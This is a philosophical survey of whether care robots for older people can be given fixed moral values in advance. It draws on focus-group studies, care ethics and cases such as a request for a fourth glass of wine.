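Imagine a robot that compares acts by simple arithmetic. For each value, it takes a score *s* for how well the act serves that value, multiplies it by a weight *w* for how much the value matters, and adds up the results. With two values, respecting a person's wishes and protecting their health, an act's total is

*w*(wishes) × *s*(wishes) + *w*(health) × *s*(health)

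Fixed weights could not reproduce even the four verdicts used to train MedEthEx, so real cases need something subtler. But the sum shows that context can change a score, a weight, or the way somebody works out the score.

Scores change with the facts. A robot that aims to prevent harm should press a patient on insulin to eat lunch on time but need not press her neighbour, because a late meal endangers only the one on insulin. A universal principle allows for this because it connects facts with verdicts, so different facts ought to give different verdicts, much as a single formula for a drug dose gives a heavy patient more than a light one. Utilitarianism, for example, has one principle for everybody but makes every verdict depend on circumstances. Because facts vary, a designer can't fix the act itself in advance, and the robot has the practical problem of finding out what the facts are.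 But a designer can fix the principle and have the robot use its sensors to find the facts, as the Andersons did.

A value's weight changes when the value matters everywhere but matters more in some places than in others. Privacy matters in both a nursing home's corridor and a resident's bedroom, but most people would say it matters more in the bedroom. This is a problem for a fixed ranking of values, though not for a fixed list. A designer can still set the ranking in advance by specifying what the weight depends on, as the Andersons could for autonomy in MedEthEx. Similarly, a robot can follow the rule "give privacy more weight in bedrooms" by checking which room it is in. This is harder if the weight depends on things that nobody can list, or on what a particular person cares about but has not yet told anyone.

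Context can also change what counts as serving a value. Two users of a robotic shower may both accept the principle "respect privacy", but the robot can't apply it without information about whether each of them minds being seen or being recorded. In more extreme cases, a value that favours an act in one setting might give no reason for it in another, or even a reason against it, and some philosophers hold that any reason can reverse in this way. If they are right, even a list of values can't safely be fixed in advance.

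### The fourth glass of wine

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who doubt that anyone should build moral machines, ask what a care robot should do when an elderly person at home asks it for a fourth glass of wine. The wine would give immediate pleasure but might damage the person's health. They argue that anyone who wants robots to make moral decisions must be able to say what distinguishes a good robot from a bad one, and that isn't obvious in this case. Poulsen and colleagues wrote their 2019 collection in reply, and it contains three different answers.

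The Andersons treat the request as an ordinary conflict of duties. Respect for autonomy favours bringing the wine, preventing harm may favour refusing, and the robot uses its learned principle to decide between them. They expect the patient's doctor to supply much of what the robot needs to know. The doctor might have told it to contact her if the patient has more than a certain number of drinks within a set time, because heavy drinking would suggest depression or interact dangerously with his medicines. In that case the robot should contact her and not bring the wine.

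For the Andersons, the context supplies facts, mainly about what alcohol would do to this man. But the doctor's instruction also includes a value judgment. If she sets the limit at three glasses, she has decided how much risk an evening's pleasure is worth, and the patient might have set it at five. Because the Andersons count following a doctor's instructions among the robot's duties, the robot would treat her judgment as if it were medical information.

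Adam Poulsen ranks wellbeing above pleasure. He regards wellbeing as an intrinsic value of care and pleasure as an extrinsic one, and he thinks designers should always secure the intrinsic values first. Elsewhere in the collection he wants robots to adapt to their users, so that a user's preferences determine how much each value matters within fixed safety limits. But the order of wellbeing and pleasure stays the same for everyone, so if a fourth glass of wine really lowers the patient's wellbeing, the robot should refuse it in every setting. The ranking helps less when it is unclear whether the two values conflict, since wine in the evening may be part of wellbeing for a man with few pleasures left.

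Erica Neely, who writes on the ethics of emerging technologies, says that whether the robot should bring the wine depends largely on what the robot is for. She follows Aristotle in holding that a good thing is one that performs its function well, so nobody can say whether a knife is good without knowing whether it is for buttering bread or butchering a deer. If the robot's job is to look after the person's health, it should probably refuse, because the person agreed to have such a robot in the house and so implicitly consented to some paternalism. If it is simply a second pair of hands, it should bring the wine. Neely compares this robot to an extendable grabber, which does not evaluate whether its user is reaching for a sock or a syringe of heroin.

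Neely then qualifies her first answer. Patients may refuse treatment or withdraw from it, so agreeing to a health robot does not give it unlimited permission to overrule them. One could add that asking for the wine may itself be a way of withdrawing consent. She also points out that health care does more than improve health. In palliative care, where the aim is to keep a dying person comfortable, the harm from a fourth glass would probably not matter if the wine made the patient feel better. Because so many considerations matter here, she thinks a care robot might do better if it could weigh them itself.

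Some invented figures show what each setting changes. Suppose the person's wishes have a weight of 2 and health a weight of 1. Bringing the wine satisfies the request (+1) and does mild harm (−1). Refusing scores zero, so the robot should bring the wine if the weighted total for bringing it is positive.

| Setting | What changes | Wishes | Health | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home, with no special risk | Nothing (the starting point) | 2 × 1 | 1 × −1 | 1, so bring it |
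| Home, with a medicine that reacts badly with alcohol | A fact | 2 × 1 | 1 × −3 | −1, so refuse |
| A rehabilitation programme that the patient joined in order to recover | A weight | 2 × 1 | 3 × −1 | −1, so refuse |
| Palliative care | The meaning of health, now understood as comfort | 2 × 1 | 1 × 1 | 3, so bring it |

The medicine and the rehabilitation programme give the same total, so a nurse who saw only the refusal could not tell which had caused it. A new prescription would be enough to reverse the refusal for the man on the medicine, but the man in rehabilitation would have to stop putting his recovery first.

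Neely's second pair of hands is harder to classify. Taken literally, her comparison with a grabber gives health no weight, which seems wrong for a machine that knows which medicines its owner takes. A human home help has no authority over her employer's drinking, but she would still have a reason to speak up if the label on his tablets warned against alcohol. Her role reduces the weight of health, or limits what she may do about it, but doesn't make health irrelevant.

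Rehabilitation can change what counts as helping, as well as how much weight helping should have. Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, describe Marie, a fictional 78-year-old woman whose leg ulcers will heal better if she moves about. She has her robot bring her drinks from the kitchen. Her nurse would rather she walked there with the robot and let it carry the drink back. Fetching someone a drink at home is clearly helpful in ordinary circumstances, but it can be unhelpful, whatever the drink, when the person is trying to regain or keep an ability.

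In the palliative case, the robot should act differently partly because the facts have changed. A disease that takes ten years to develop can't harm someone who will die within weeks. Whether the robot's values must also change depends on how the designer defined them. If she defined "doing good" as improving health, she would have to change the definition for dying patients. If she defined it as serving the patient's overall good, she could keep the definition and give the robot new facts. The broader definition applies to every patient, but it gives the robot less guidance because it doesn't specify whether a particular patient's good lies in comfort or in recovery.

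### Which values people recognise

Draper and Sorell used Marie's story and three others to find out what potential users of care robots think. They worked on ACCOMPANY, a European project to develop a robot companion for older people who live alone and are becoming frail but can still think clearly. They had already proposed six values for such a robot: autonomy, safety, privacy, social connectedness, independence (acting on one's choices without much help) and enablement (gaining or regaining everyday abilities). They then held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The 123 participants, who were older people, family carers and paid carers, recognised all six values and did not seem to raise any entirely new ones.

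*A context-specific analysis of ethical principles relevant for AI-assisted decision-making* (Schlicht and Räker, 2023) reports a similar result for the principles of medical ethics, based on interviews with 15 nurses and 13 residents in German care homes. In two scenarios, one about bodily care and one about social care, a nurse must decide whether to provide care against a resident's expressed will. In the third, a short-staffed nurse must choose between comforting one distressed person and doing the routine work for many. Although the researchers did not define any principles for them, the participants' reasoning clearly reflected beneficence, respect for autonomy and justice.

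The methods of both studies made this agreement more likely. Draper and Sorell wrote their stories to bring the six values into conflict, then searched the transcripts for those values. They acknowledge that their choice of stories almost certainly biased the results and that, for example, a robot that expressed affection might have prompted people to mention other values. Schlicht and Räker designed their scenarios to raise the three principles they were studying. They left out non-maleficence, partly to avoid upsetting the residents.

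The same caution applies to the literature. In their review, Leineweber and colleagues sorted the issues they found under 60 broad headings, many of which form opposing pairs. Robots may restore privacy or infringe it, connect people or isolate them, and adapt care to individual needs or fail to do so. Writers who disagree about whether a robot is good for privacy evidently agree that privacy matters. But the reviewers had decided beforehand to count something as an ethical aspect only if it promoted or violated one of five principles, or brought them into conflict. These were the four principles of medical ethics and explicability.

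A more open method produces a longer list of values. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* concerns a robot that would remind nursing-home residents about therapy sessions and accompany them there. The researchers recruited 23 people at one home: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. They first asked open questions about what mattered in each of the robot's six tasks, then showed participants cards naming 14 values and asked them to pick three for each task. Every card was picked at least once, and the researchers identified eight further values in what people said, including individuality, collaboration, efficiency and humour.

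Participants also stressed calmness, which the researchers had not expected to matter so much. They wanted a robot that moved and spoke slowly, because residents are easily overwhelmed. The researchers say calmness might not matter to the same people if the robot were running a quiz. So a designer who consults the literature will probably find most of the values people care about, but may miss one that matters for a particular task.

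### How people rank them

Draper and Sorell had argued in earlier work that autonomy should override the other five values. Their participants tended to agree, except on safety, but they usually looked for a compromise before ranking any values. In one story, Frank is 89 and has one friend left to talk to about fishing. His daughter wants the robot to encourage him to join an online fishing forum, but he says he is too old to make new friends. One participant suggested letting him try the forum before he turned it down.

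When compromise failed, the older participants tended to think that the older person's wishes should prevail, and family carers accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers were less willing to give in. Participants in all three groups gave less weight to the choices of someone who was losing their mental abilities, especially if those choices were dangerous. The weight given to autonomy therefore depended on both who was making the choice and who was judging it.

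The exception for safety was clearest in the story of Louis, who is 75 and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, but he once lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law, who had to look after him, want the robot to alert them whenever he falls. Louis objects. In every group, the predominant feeling was that the robot should call for help after a fall even if the person had told it not to. Most participants would let Louis choose whom it called and, within narrow limits, how long it waited, but would not let him switch the alarm off completely. They did not agree on exactly how long the robot should wait, though one Dutch carer suggested ten minutes.

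Participants did not extend the exception to every risk. They accepted reminders to take prescribed medicine, but were much more divided about having a robot stop people smoking, drinking, sitting still or eating badly. Some doubted that a robot meant to help older people should limit their freedom to take risks with their own health. Anyone who shares that doubt has a reason to let the robot bring the fourth glass of wine, at least to a person at home with no special risk. These responses count against both Poulsen's ranking and Neely's first answer as descriptions of what users want.

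Like Neely, participants judged the robot by its role. They expected it to obey when they thought of it as a servant, but some who thought of it as part of the health service were unhappy that Louis could use it to play poker online, because they would not expect a nurse to suggest a game of poker. Participants also appealed to prior agreement, as Neely does, and said that someone who has chosen to have the robot should accept what it does. Draper and Sorell agree only if the person knew what the robot could do, had a say in which functions to use, and knew how to refuse or stop cooperating.

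In the nursing-home study, how highly autonomy ranks depends on how it is measured. Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety, with autonomy well down the list. The researchers suggest that this reflects the robot's job, since safety matters throughout the journey to therapy, whereas autonomy comes up mainly when a resident refuses to go. When the groups discussed a refusal, they all agreed that the resident's decision should stand, though everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try to persuade them first. One relative said, "It should motivate but not decide". A robot that weighted values by how often people mentioned them would override refusals that every group thought it should respect.

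Safety could come first even in that home. Some residents wanted to walk back from therapy alone, but a caregiver objected that some of them cannot assess the danger and that staff might not find them afterwards. Part of this disagreement is about facts, since a resident with good balance and a good sense of direction runs little risk. The rest is about how much risk a resident may choose to take, which more information about her balance would not settle.

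People's jobs also affect how they rank values. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* describes a study in which a different Kim and colleagues presented two dilemmas to medical staff and caregivers. The groups made similar decisions about a patient who ignored a robot's reminders to take medicine, but they disagreed about a robot that filmed an older adult in the bathroom to detect falls. The medical staff worried about the person's dignity and wanted the robot to respect a request to stop filming, while the caregivers thought they needed the observation to do their job. The team then designed software that analyses the movement of a person's joints without storing the camera images. This reduced the conflict between dignity and safety, though it didn't settle which group had ranked them correctly.

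### One word, several meanings

Disagreements about meaning are harder to notice, because people can use the same word without realising they mean different things by it. In the nursing-home study, residents associated respect with recognising their rights, for instance by accepting their decisions. Two relatives thought a respectful robot should also show some authority, politely, since residents might otherwise ignore its guidance. If a resident refuses therapy, a robot built to the residents' idea of respect accepts her decision, while one built to the relatives' idea may press her. If a questionnaire asked both groups only whether respect was important, their answers would not reveal this difference.

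The residents had different preferences about privacy. Some were satisfied if the robot knocked and then came in, while another wanted it to ask for permission. "Respect privacy" covers both preferences, and so does the more specific "do not enter without warning", but a robot that knocks and enters satisfies only one. This difference, at least, is easy to handle, because a robot can ask each resident what she prefers and remember the answer.

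Sometimes privacy depends on who receives the information. Draper and Sorell's participants had little objection to a robot passing health data to professionals for treatment, but they worried about it telling the family. One older participant thought that Louis's daughters-in-law should hear about the falls he could not get up from, and about little else. A designer who treats privacy only as a limit on how much data the robot shares will therefore get some cases wrong, because someone may accept a doctor seeing a blood-pressure reading but find it intrusive for a relative to see it.

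Schlicht and Räker found two conceptions of autonomy among nurses and residents, individual and relational. In individual autonomy, the resident decides for herself, free from interference, and the nurse gives her the information she needs. In relational autonomy, people exercise their autonomy through relationships. A nurse can then preserve it by deciding together with the resident, or by protecting her sense of who she is, even if she can no longer make decisions alone. Suppose a woman with dementia who has always dressed smartly refuses to change a stained blouse. Individual autonomy favours leaving her as she is, if she can still make that decision. Relational autonomy may favour gently encouraging her to change, because that preserves something she has cared about all her life.

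Participants were similarly split over justice. Some thought nurses should divide their time and attention equally, while others thought they should do so according to need. If a robot has an hour to spend with two residents, one distressed and the other content, the first view gives each of them thirty minutes, while the second might give the distressed resident fifty. Both are recognisable forms of fairness, so a designer who programs a robot to "treat residents fairly" has not yet chosen between them. One nurse suspected that software would default to recommending whatever served the most residents, regardless of how any of them felt.

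The German interviews do not refute principlism, since Beauchamp and Childress always held that people must specify and balance the principles. Schlicht and Räker quote a passage in which Beauchamp and Childress count cultural expectations and precedents among the things that help to set the weights. But the interviews are a reason not to build a robot that has only the names of the four principles and no way of finding out what they mean to the people around it.

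### Comparing countries

Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison between countries in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*. They recruited 298 people with healthcare experience through an online platform, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each participant watched videos of four robots, which delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, measured vital signs or supported people as they walked. Participants rated each robot on seven-point scales and could write about the ethical issues it raised.

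Both groups judged the robots favourably, with average ethical ratings between 5.8 and 6.5 for every robot. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated one robot relative to another, and group membership explained only about 1% of the variation in ethical ratings. They differed more in whether they expected to use the robots. Participants in Mexico and Chile had more positive attitudes towards them but were less likely to say they would use them within the next two years. The researchers suggest that cost may explain this, because the Latin American participants often mentioned the price of robots and unequal access to technology. If so, the difference comes largely from conditions in each health system rather than from people's values.

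Participants in all three countries thought that robots should treat people impartially, but their written answers revealed differences in what they meant that the ratings could not have shown. Those in the United States mostly worried about biased algorithms and training data, while those in Mexico and Chile mostly worried about who could afford a robot. A manufacturer could address the American concern by testing its software on a wide range of patients, yet leave the Latin American one unresolved by charging too much. Participants in all three countries also mentioned privacy, but only those in the United States regularly linked it to the federal law that protects health information.

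The robot's task also affected what people said about a value. When participants discussed whether robots strengthen or weaken people's abilities, they were mostly positive about the walking robot, which could give patients back some independence. They were mostly negative about the robot that measured vital signs, because they feared that nurses would lose that skill. Participants valued human abilities in both cases, but expected the two robots to affect them differently.

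Londoño and colleagues' results are limited evidence about culture itself. They treated Mexico and Chile as one group, and their study cannot separate the effects of culture from those of language, income or the health system. Their participants worked in or were connected with health care, so the results do not show what patients in those countries think. Draper and Sorell carried out their study in three countries but analysed the results by group (older people, family carers and paid carers), not by nationality.

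The wider literature doesn't fill the gap. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, examined 43 papers on values in social robotics and found that their authors worked in North America and Western Europe and mostly studied people from the same regions. A value that appears in nearly all of these papers may be universal, or it may be common among the kinds of people researchers have asked. The available studies are therefore weak evidence for Beauchamp and Childress's claim that everyone committed to morality shares certain norms, since they could hardly have found a culture that lacked those norms.

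### What disagreement can show

Nearly all of this evidence is what people said about robots they had only read about or watched on a screen. Londoño and colleagues warn that reactions to real robots in clinics may differ. A woman who tells a focus group that a robot should always report falls might feel differently once she has fallen and the robot is about to ring her daughter. Observing how she uses a real alarm would give better evidence of what she would accept. It still wouldn't show what the robot ought to do, because people can make choices they later regret or were pressured into.

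Disagreement by itself also doesn't show that no answer is correct. Two doctors can disagree about whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, even though it either is or isn't one. People may disagree about Louis because they have different estimates of the danger of lying on the floor for an hour, because some of them would have to nurse him afterwards, or because "independence" means living without help to one of them and staying out of a care home to another. In all these cases, there could still be a best thing for the robot to do. To show that there isn't one, a critic would need to find people who agreed about the facts, meant the same thing by their words and had no personal stake, but who still disagreed, and then argue that neither side had made a mistake. None of these studies attempted that.

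In their review, Leineweber and colleagues put some issues in a separate group of "unsettled questions", which either need a judgement about the particular context or rest on claims that need more investigation or debate. These are different reasons for leaving a question open. More research might settle whether companion robots make people lonelier, but somebody would still have to know a particular widow to decide whether she should have one.

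Agreement among participants doesn't prove that a view is right either. Draper and Sorell thought that some of their participants' views were highly paternalistic and might reflect general attitudes to older people. If so, the consensus that a robot should call for help against Louis's wishes could be partly a shared prejudice, even though some older people agreed with it.

However, disagreement makes a designer's job harder. Even if one way of balancing privacy and safety is right for Louis, the designer has little reason to be confident that she has found it, because she has never met him and people who have thought carefully about cases like his give different answers. If she builds the wrong answer into the robots, they will make the same mistake with every customer who resembles Louis.

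## The argument that good care is settled within the caring relationship

Some philosophers think that what counts as good care for Louis is settled only while somebody is looking after him. On this view, a designer who has never met Louis not only lacks information about him but also could not discover beforehand what good care for him would be, however many focus groups she ran. These philosophers draw on care ethics, a family of moral views that starts from relationships of dependence and the needs of particular people.

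### Care ethics

Care ethics began with the psychologist Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982). Lawrence Kohlberg had proposed a scale of moral development on which mature people reason from universal principles. According to Chan's summary in *Trust in and Ethical Design of Carebots* (2020), Gilligan replied that women discussing moral dilemmas tended to focus more on empathy and compassion, and that this approach to morality was different but not inferior. Nel Noddings later wrote that a carer is "engrossed" in the person she cares for, attending to how the world looks to him without imposing her own view.

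Writers on robots rely most on the political theorist Joan Tronto. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993) she divided care into four phases and matched each with a moral quality, as Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*. Imagine a woman who has begun to refuse her evening tablet:

- Attentiveness belongs to "caring about", the phase in which somebody notices a need. Her carer sees that she refuses only the large tablets and winces when she swallows.
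- Responsibility belongs to "taking care of". The carer accepts that it is up to her to do something about it, even if nothing in her contract mentions it.
- Competence belongs to "care-giving". The carer finds out whether the medicine comes as a liquid and measures the dose correctly.
- Responsiveness belongs to "care-receiving". The carer watches how the woman takes to the liquid and tries something else if it is no better.

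Tronto treats competence as a moral quality because someone who means well but does the job badly has not cared well. She would not accept the excuse that the carer followed a professional code. She later added a fifth phase, "caring with", in which the citizens of a democracy share the work of care and come to trust one another to do it.

### From the relationship to the robot

Chan writes that determining universal values in advance for care robots is "at best unwise (and at worst, impossible)", because designers have to attend to the contexts in which the values will apply. He says little more in support of this. Poulsen and Burmeister (2019), in *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*, supply a fuller argument, which runs roughly as follows:

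1. Good care meets the needs of a particular person, as those needs show themselves in the relationship between that person and the carer.
2. General values do not say when, how or how much to act on them.
3. A robot's designers stand outside the relationship, because they finish their work before it begins.
4. So no list of values that designers draw up beforehand can determine what good care for this person will be.
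5. A robot that acts on such a list anyway is likely to treat different people alike.

Statements 1 to 3 are the premises for statement 4, a version of the claim that the task is impossible. Statement 5 predicts a bad result, so it supports only the claim that the task is unwise.

Poulsen and Burmeister give the example of a nurse who believes she has a duty to help others. The duty doesn't specify whom to help, when, how or how much, so she works this out as she goes along. They therefore call good care "determinative in practice" rather than in theory. They fear that care of the elderly could turn into "elderly management" if designers, companies and sample groups of users settle everything instead.

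Poulsen and Burmeister credit the phrase to Tom Beauchamp, an unexpected ally, since he and James Childress devised the four principles of medical ethics. The source is presumably *Does Ethical Theory Have a Future in Bioethics?* (2004), his article on whether medical ethics still needs philosophical theory. Beauchamp observes that moral philosophers have usually stated their theories in the most general terms. He also looked through a book of nineteen essays on reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together, and couldn't find an example of anyone using it on a practical problem. Beauchamp is complaining that theories seldom settle what to do. Poulsen and Burmeister go further by saying that the carer and the patient settle it between them, and they have to defend that claim themselves.

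Respess (2026), in *Care Norms and Carebots*, reports a stronger view from the care ethicist Maurice Hamington, for whom good care is a set of norms that emerge from particular relationships, largely through humble inquiry, inclusive connection and responsive action. If he is right, Louis's carer does more than discover how existing values apply to him. The two of them also create some of the norms together. Those norms did not exist before they met, so a designer could not have listed them in advance. For instance, they might come to understand that when Louis turns his chair to the window, he wants to be left alone for an hour. The carer would then wrong him by interrupting.

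However, promises also create obligations that did not exist before. Nobody could have listed in advance what Louis's carer would promise him, yet keeping promises is one of Ross's duties. Similarly, "respect the understandings you have reached with people" is a general principle that covers the understanding about the chair by the window. So new norms can emerge from a relationship even if the reason for following them is the same everywhere.

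### What general values leave open

Poulsen and Burmeister are right that general values leave much undecided, but a principle can be incomplete and still be true. "Drive carefully" doesn't specify a speed, yet it is good advice on every road and rules out some ways of driving. "Respect privacy" likewise counts against a robot entering a bedroom unannounced with its camera on.

Poulsen and Burmeister accept that safety, which the law obliges carers to ensure, can be fixed in advance. They want designers to build some values into the robot permanently and leave others for each patient to rank. They therefore object to fixing a complete set of instructions in advance, but not to fixing some values.

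They also imagine a robot that aims at "good care", takes this to mean avoiding harm, and confines patients to bed to prevent falls. They conclude that a robot needs to understand context as a human carer does. But the example supports adding another value just as well. The robot is dangerous because it acts only to prevent harm, and a designer who also made it value liberty would have given it a reason to let people get up.

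Designers can also make values more specific, as the Andersons did for refusals of treatment in MedEthEx. Pirni and colleagues doubt that anyone can extend this approach to ordinary life. The more rules a robot has, the more often they conflict, and in their view any rule for settling the conflicts will probably produce further dilemmas.

Pirni and colleagues do not think a single supreme principle would help either. Suppose a robot has to promote wellbeing, and a fire breaks out while its owner has guests. If everyone's wellbeing counts equally, the robot should not automatically save its owner first. But people may not buy a robot that would leave them in the fire, and if fewer people have care robots, overall wellbeing may fall. They add that the designer must decide whether wellbeing means a longer life, happiness or the satisfaction of preferences, and how far into the future to count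 it.

These are good reasons to think designers cannot fix every act beforehand. Few defenders of advance principles claim otherwise, and the Andersons leave the choice of act to the robot. Statement 4 is true if "determine" means "settle each act", but then it does not conflict with their position. If "determine" means "state correctly which values matter", the premise about when, how and how much does not support the statement.

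### Designing for a care practice

Designers can also get closer to the caring relationship than the argument implies. The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe has developed a method for this called care-centred value-sensitive design. It adapts value-sensitive design, which builds social values into a technology from the start.

In her presentation of the method, van Wynsberghe, in *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, asks designers to look at five components:

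- the context, such as a hospital ward, a nursing home or a private house;
- the practice, such as lifting, bathing or feeding;
- the actors, including the person who receives the care;
- the type of robot, which may enable a carer to do something, assist her or replace her;
- the way in which Tronto's four moral elements appear in the practice.

She speaks of practices rather than tasks because how carers do something matters as well as what they do, and because one practice affects the next. A nurse bathing a patient chats to him, gets the water temperature right and gains his trust. The patient may then be more honest about his symptoms and readier to take his medicine. A designer who thought of bathing only as the task of getting the patient clean would not expect a bathing robot to affect whether the patient takes his medicine.

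Under this method, the designer describes the current practice, then the robot and what it can do, and then the practice with the robot in it. Van Wynsberghe applies the method to lifting a nursing-home resident out of bed. The home already uses a mechanical lift, which the nurse operates by remote control. RI-MAN, a robot from Japan's Riken Institute, would lift the resident by itself. HAL, from the company Cyberdyne, is an exoskeleton the nurse wears to take some of the weight. The table shows who or what supplies each element in her account. She calls Tronto's responsiveness "reciprocity".

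| Element | Mechanical lift | RI-MAN | HAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attentiveness | The nurse, who also has to watch the remote control | The robot | The nurse and the resident |
| Responsibility | The nurse and the lift | The robot | The nurse and the robot |
| Competence | The lift, for angle, speed and duration, but not for the social side | The robot | The nurse and the robot |
| Reciprocity | The nurse, who judges whether and when the lifting has happened | The robot | The nurse and the resident |

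With the mechanical lift, the nurse is in the room but does not touch the resident, who hangs too high for eye contact. RI-MAN requires no human contact at all. Any trust the resident develops is in the robot, and van Wynsberghe asks whether he will still trust the nurse later. She concludes that HAL is the ethically sound choice in hospitals and nursing homes, where patients and carers need to establish trust, but that RI-MAN may suit a private home.

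This reasoning rests on descriptions rather than a trial, and the descriptions are open to dispute. Carers who use a mechanical lift usually talk to the resident, steady her and ask her to help, so they may already be more attentive than the table shows. A nurse wearing the exoskeleton is free to look at the resident but may not do so.

The example matters to the argument because van Wynsberghe chose between two robots without knowing any of the residents. She could do so because some facts about lifting, such as where the nurse's eyes and hands are, hold for nearly everyone a nurse lifts. She also applies the same four elements in every setting and argues that they cover the values of the World Health Organization and of nursing homes' mission statements. Designers interpret and prioritize these values differently depending on the context and the practice.

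Van Wynsberghe's method therefore brings designers closer to the caring relationship, but they remain outside it. A resident who hates being held by strangers might prefer RI-MAN, and a designer who has studied only the practice of lifting would not know this. For this reason, Poulsen and Burmeister object that the method still leaves designers to make trade-offs between values that belong to the patient and the carer. The method also has practical difficulties. More than a decade after van Wynsberghe first proposed it, Landuyt (2026), in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, set out to turn it into something robotics engineers can use.

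### Good care as negotiation

*From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) reports a field study in Austria that used her method to ask carers and the people they look after what good care is. The researchers knew of no earlier empirical study that had followed it. They accompanied seven care workers for four to eight hours each, in a care home and a home-care service. They then interviewed six care workers and held three workshops, in each of which one care worker and one resident discussed good care using cards based on van Wynsberghe's components. Seven care workers and three residents took part in the interviews and workshops. The researchers did not assume that the values that came up would be Tronto's elements.

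Much of the care that participants described was negotiated. A care worker and her client divide the washing-up according to what the client can manage that day, or the client walks as far as she can and uses a wheelchair for the rest of the way. One resident goes out to the garden when she isn't in pain and stays in her room when she is, and she appreciates that staff accept either choice. A client who was ashamed of a wound let only one worker dress it. Someone who had not met these people could not have known any of this, and some of it changed from day to day.

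Relatives also take part in the negotiation. Care workers rely on them when a resident can no longer say what she wants, but one worker said that relatives often want something different from what the resident wants. The relationship that is supposed to settle what good care is may therefore include three or more people who disagree.

The caring relationship doesn't always settle what good care is. When residents with advanced dementia cannot express themselves, care workers watch their faces and draw on what they know of them. One care worker admitted that staff then do what they suspect is best, "but maybe that is not right". Her doubt makes sense only if staff can be wrong about what is best, so good care can't simply be whatever the resident and staff arrive at.

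The study also found parts of good care that are fixed beforehand. Staff work from a care plan that prescribes what each person should receive, and several described balancing the plan against what the person wanted at the time. When a woman with dementia refused to eat, her care worker tried to persuade her to take at least a spoonful or two, or something to drink. The worker negotiated only the amount and took the woman's need for food as given. Routine also mattered, because clients came to trust workers who did the same things in the same way at the same time each morning. Those with dementia could become confused and resist when an unfamiliar person arrived.

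A care worker on her first visit knows as little about the client as a robot's designer does. One worker explained that she starts with small things, such as washing the client's back, and lets the person get used to her before taking on more. This is a general rule for dealing with strangers, and a designer could give it to a robot.

The researchers acknowledge that their results mainly reflect the views of care workers. They excluded residents with moderate or severe dementia because the workshops would not have suited them, so the people for whom negotiation is hardest did not take part.

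The study also bears on the prediction that robots with fixed values will treat people alike. Care plans and time pressure already push human carers to do so, and residents said they could tell when a worker was in a hurry. Nobody has shown that a robot with fixed values would do worse than hurried staff. Much would depend on what the designer had fixed. A robot that wakes everyone at seven standardises their mornings, but one that respects everyone's privacy can still treat them differently if it can ask each of them what privacy requires. Letting the robot learn would not necessarily prevent standardisation either, because a robot that adjusts to each resident might still notice only what its sensors can measure. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* argues that technological mediation in general makes attentiveness data-driven and standardises competence.

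### When the relationship is the problem

A son might live with his elderly mother and look after her skilfully, noticing when she is cold and never forgetting her medicine. He also opens her post, decides when she goes to bed and turns her friends away at the door because visitors tire her. She is grateful and says so. If good care is settled within the caring relationship, a robot that joined this household should learn to turn her friends away too.

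Judging that the son is doing something wrong requires a standard from outside the household. *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (2012) holds that a carer's duty to keep someone safe must be weighed against the person's rights to liberty, privacy and protection from psychological harm. The duty does not justify every means, since a straitjacket and a padded room would keep almost anyone safe. The same work holds that these trade-offs must be resolved case by case, so it combines outside standards with close attention to the person receiving care.

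Carers need protection too. Chan cites Tronto's worry that caring can become so burdensome that carers have no life outside it. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* proposes adding the problem of exploitation to van Wynsberghe's framework. A daughter who is always attentive and responsive may be giving her father excellent care but sacrificing more than he has a right to ask.

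A care ethicist could reply that the son isn't caring well. Tronto wants institutions that provide care to recognise relations of power, and she thinks people who need care should be able to state their needs and choose how others meet them. The son fails that standard because he never asks his mother whether she would like to see her friends.

The reply is convincing, but it makes the argument from care practice depend on at least one universal principle. If the son is at fault for being unresponsive, then carers in every household ought to be responsive, even where nobody has thought of it. A designer can build a version of this principle into the robot before it leaves the factory. For example, the robot could check how the resident reacts after each prompt and stop if she pulls away.

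Care ethicists might answer that responsiveness is a skill people learn by caring for others, not by obeying instructions. This may well be true of people. Tronto herself says that resolving the conflicts within care takes more than telling carers to be attentive, responsible, competent and responsive. But then her four elements are incomplete in the same way as autonomy and beneficence. Anyone who rejects the principles of medical ethics because they don't specify when, how or how much to act would have to reject Tronto's elements for the same reason.

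### Care ethics for a machine that cannot care

In its strongest form, the argument counts against all care robots, not just those with fixed principles. If good care requires two people who can affect each other, a robot that learns a resident's wishes at run-time is as much outside the relationship as its designer is. Respess describes empathy as a felt acknowledgement that both parties are vulnerable, and doubts that robots will have it. Human carers should therefore supply the norms, and robots should be at most apprentices. Poulsen and Burmeister reply that a robot can care well without any inner experience if it understands the patient's situation.

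Respess has also worked on the practical side of the problem. *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, by Respess, Blalock, Lobaton and their colleagues, describes a pilot study that introduced Sava, a humanoid Pepper robot, to 11 older adults and nine family caregivers. They conclude that such robots need transparent "ethical guidance functions" that specify the correct course of action. For instance, a robot has to tell an intruder from a neighbour who heard a fall, and determine when to offer medicine that the patient has not asked for. This is consistent with the view that norms emerge from relationships, because if a machine can't take part in working out the norms, people have more reason to state them for it.

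Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, goes further and argues that care ethics is the wrong framework for humanoid care robots. Care ethics was developed for relationships between human beings, and it assumes a carer with motives, emotions and the capacity to give something back. A robot's "motivation" is only a programmed stimulus. Care ethics also offers little guidance on who is responsible for a faulty design, since nobody designs human carers. Tamir proposes an "ethics of techno-care" for a relationship with three parties: the person, the robot and the human carer who uses it. Its elements include design that is sensitive to human care, privacy, accountability, respect for cultural differences and no more deception than the person's wellbeing requires. For example, a robot that helps someone undress might turn its head away, in keeping with Western etiquette.

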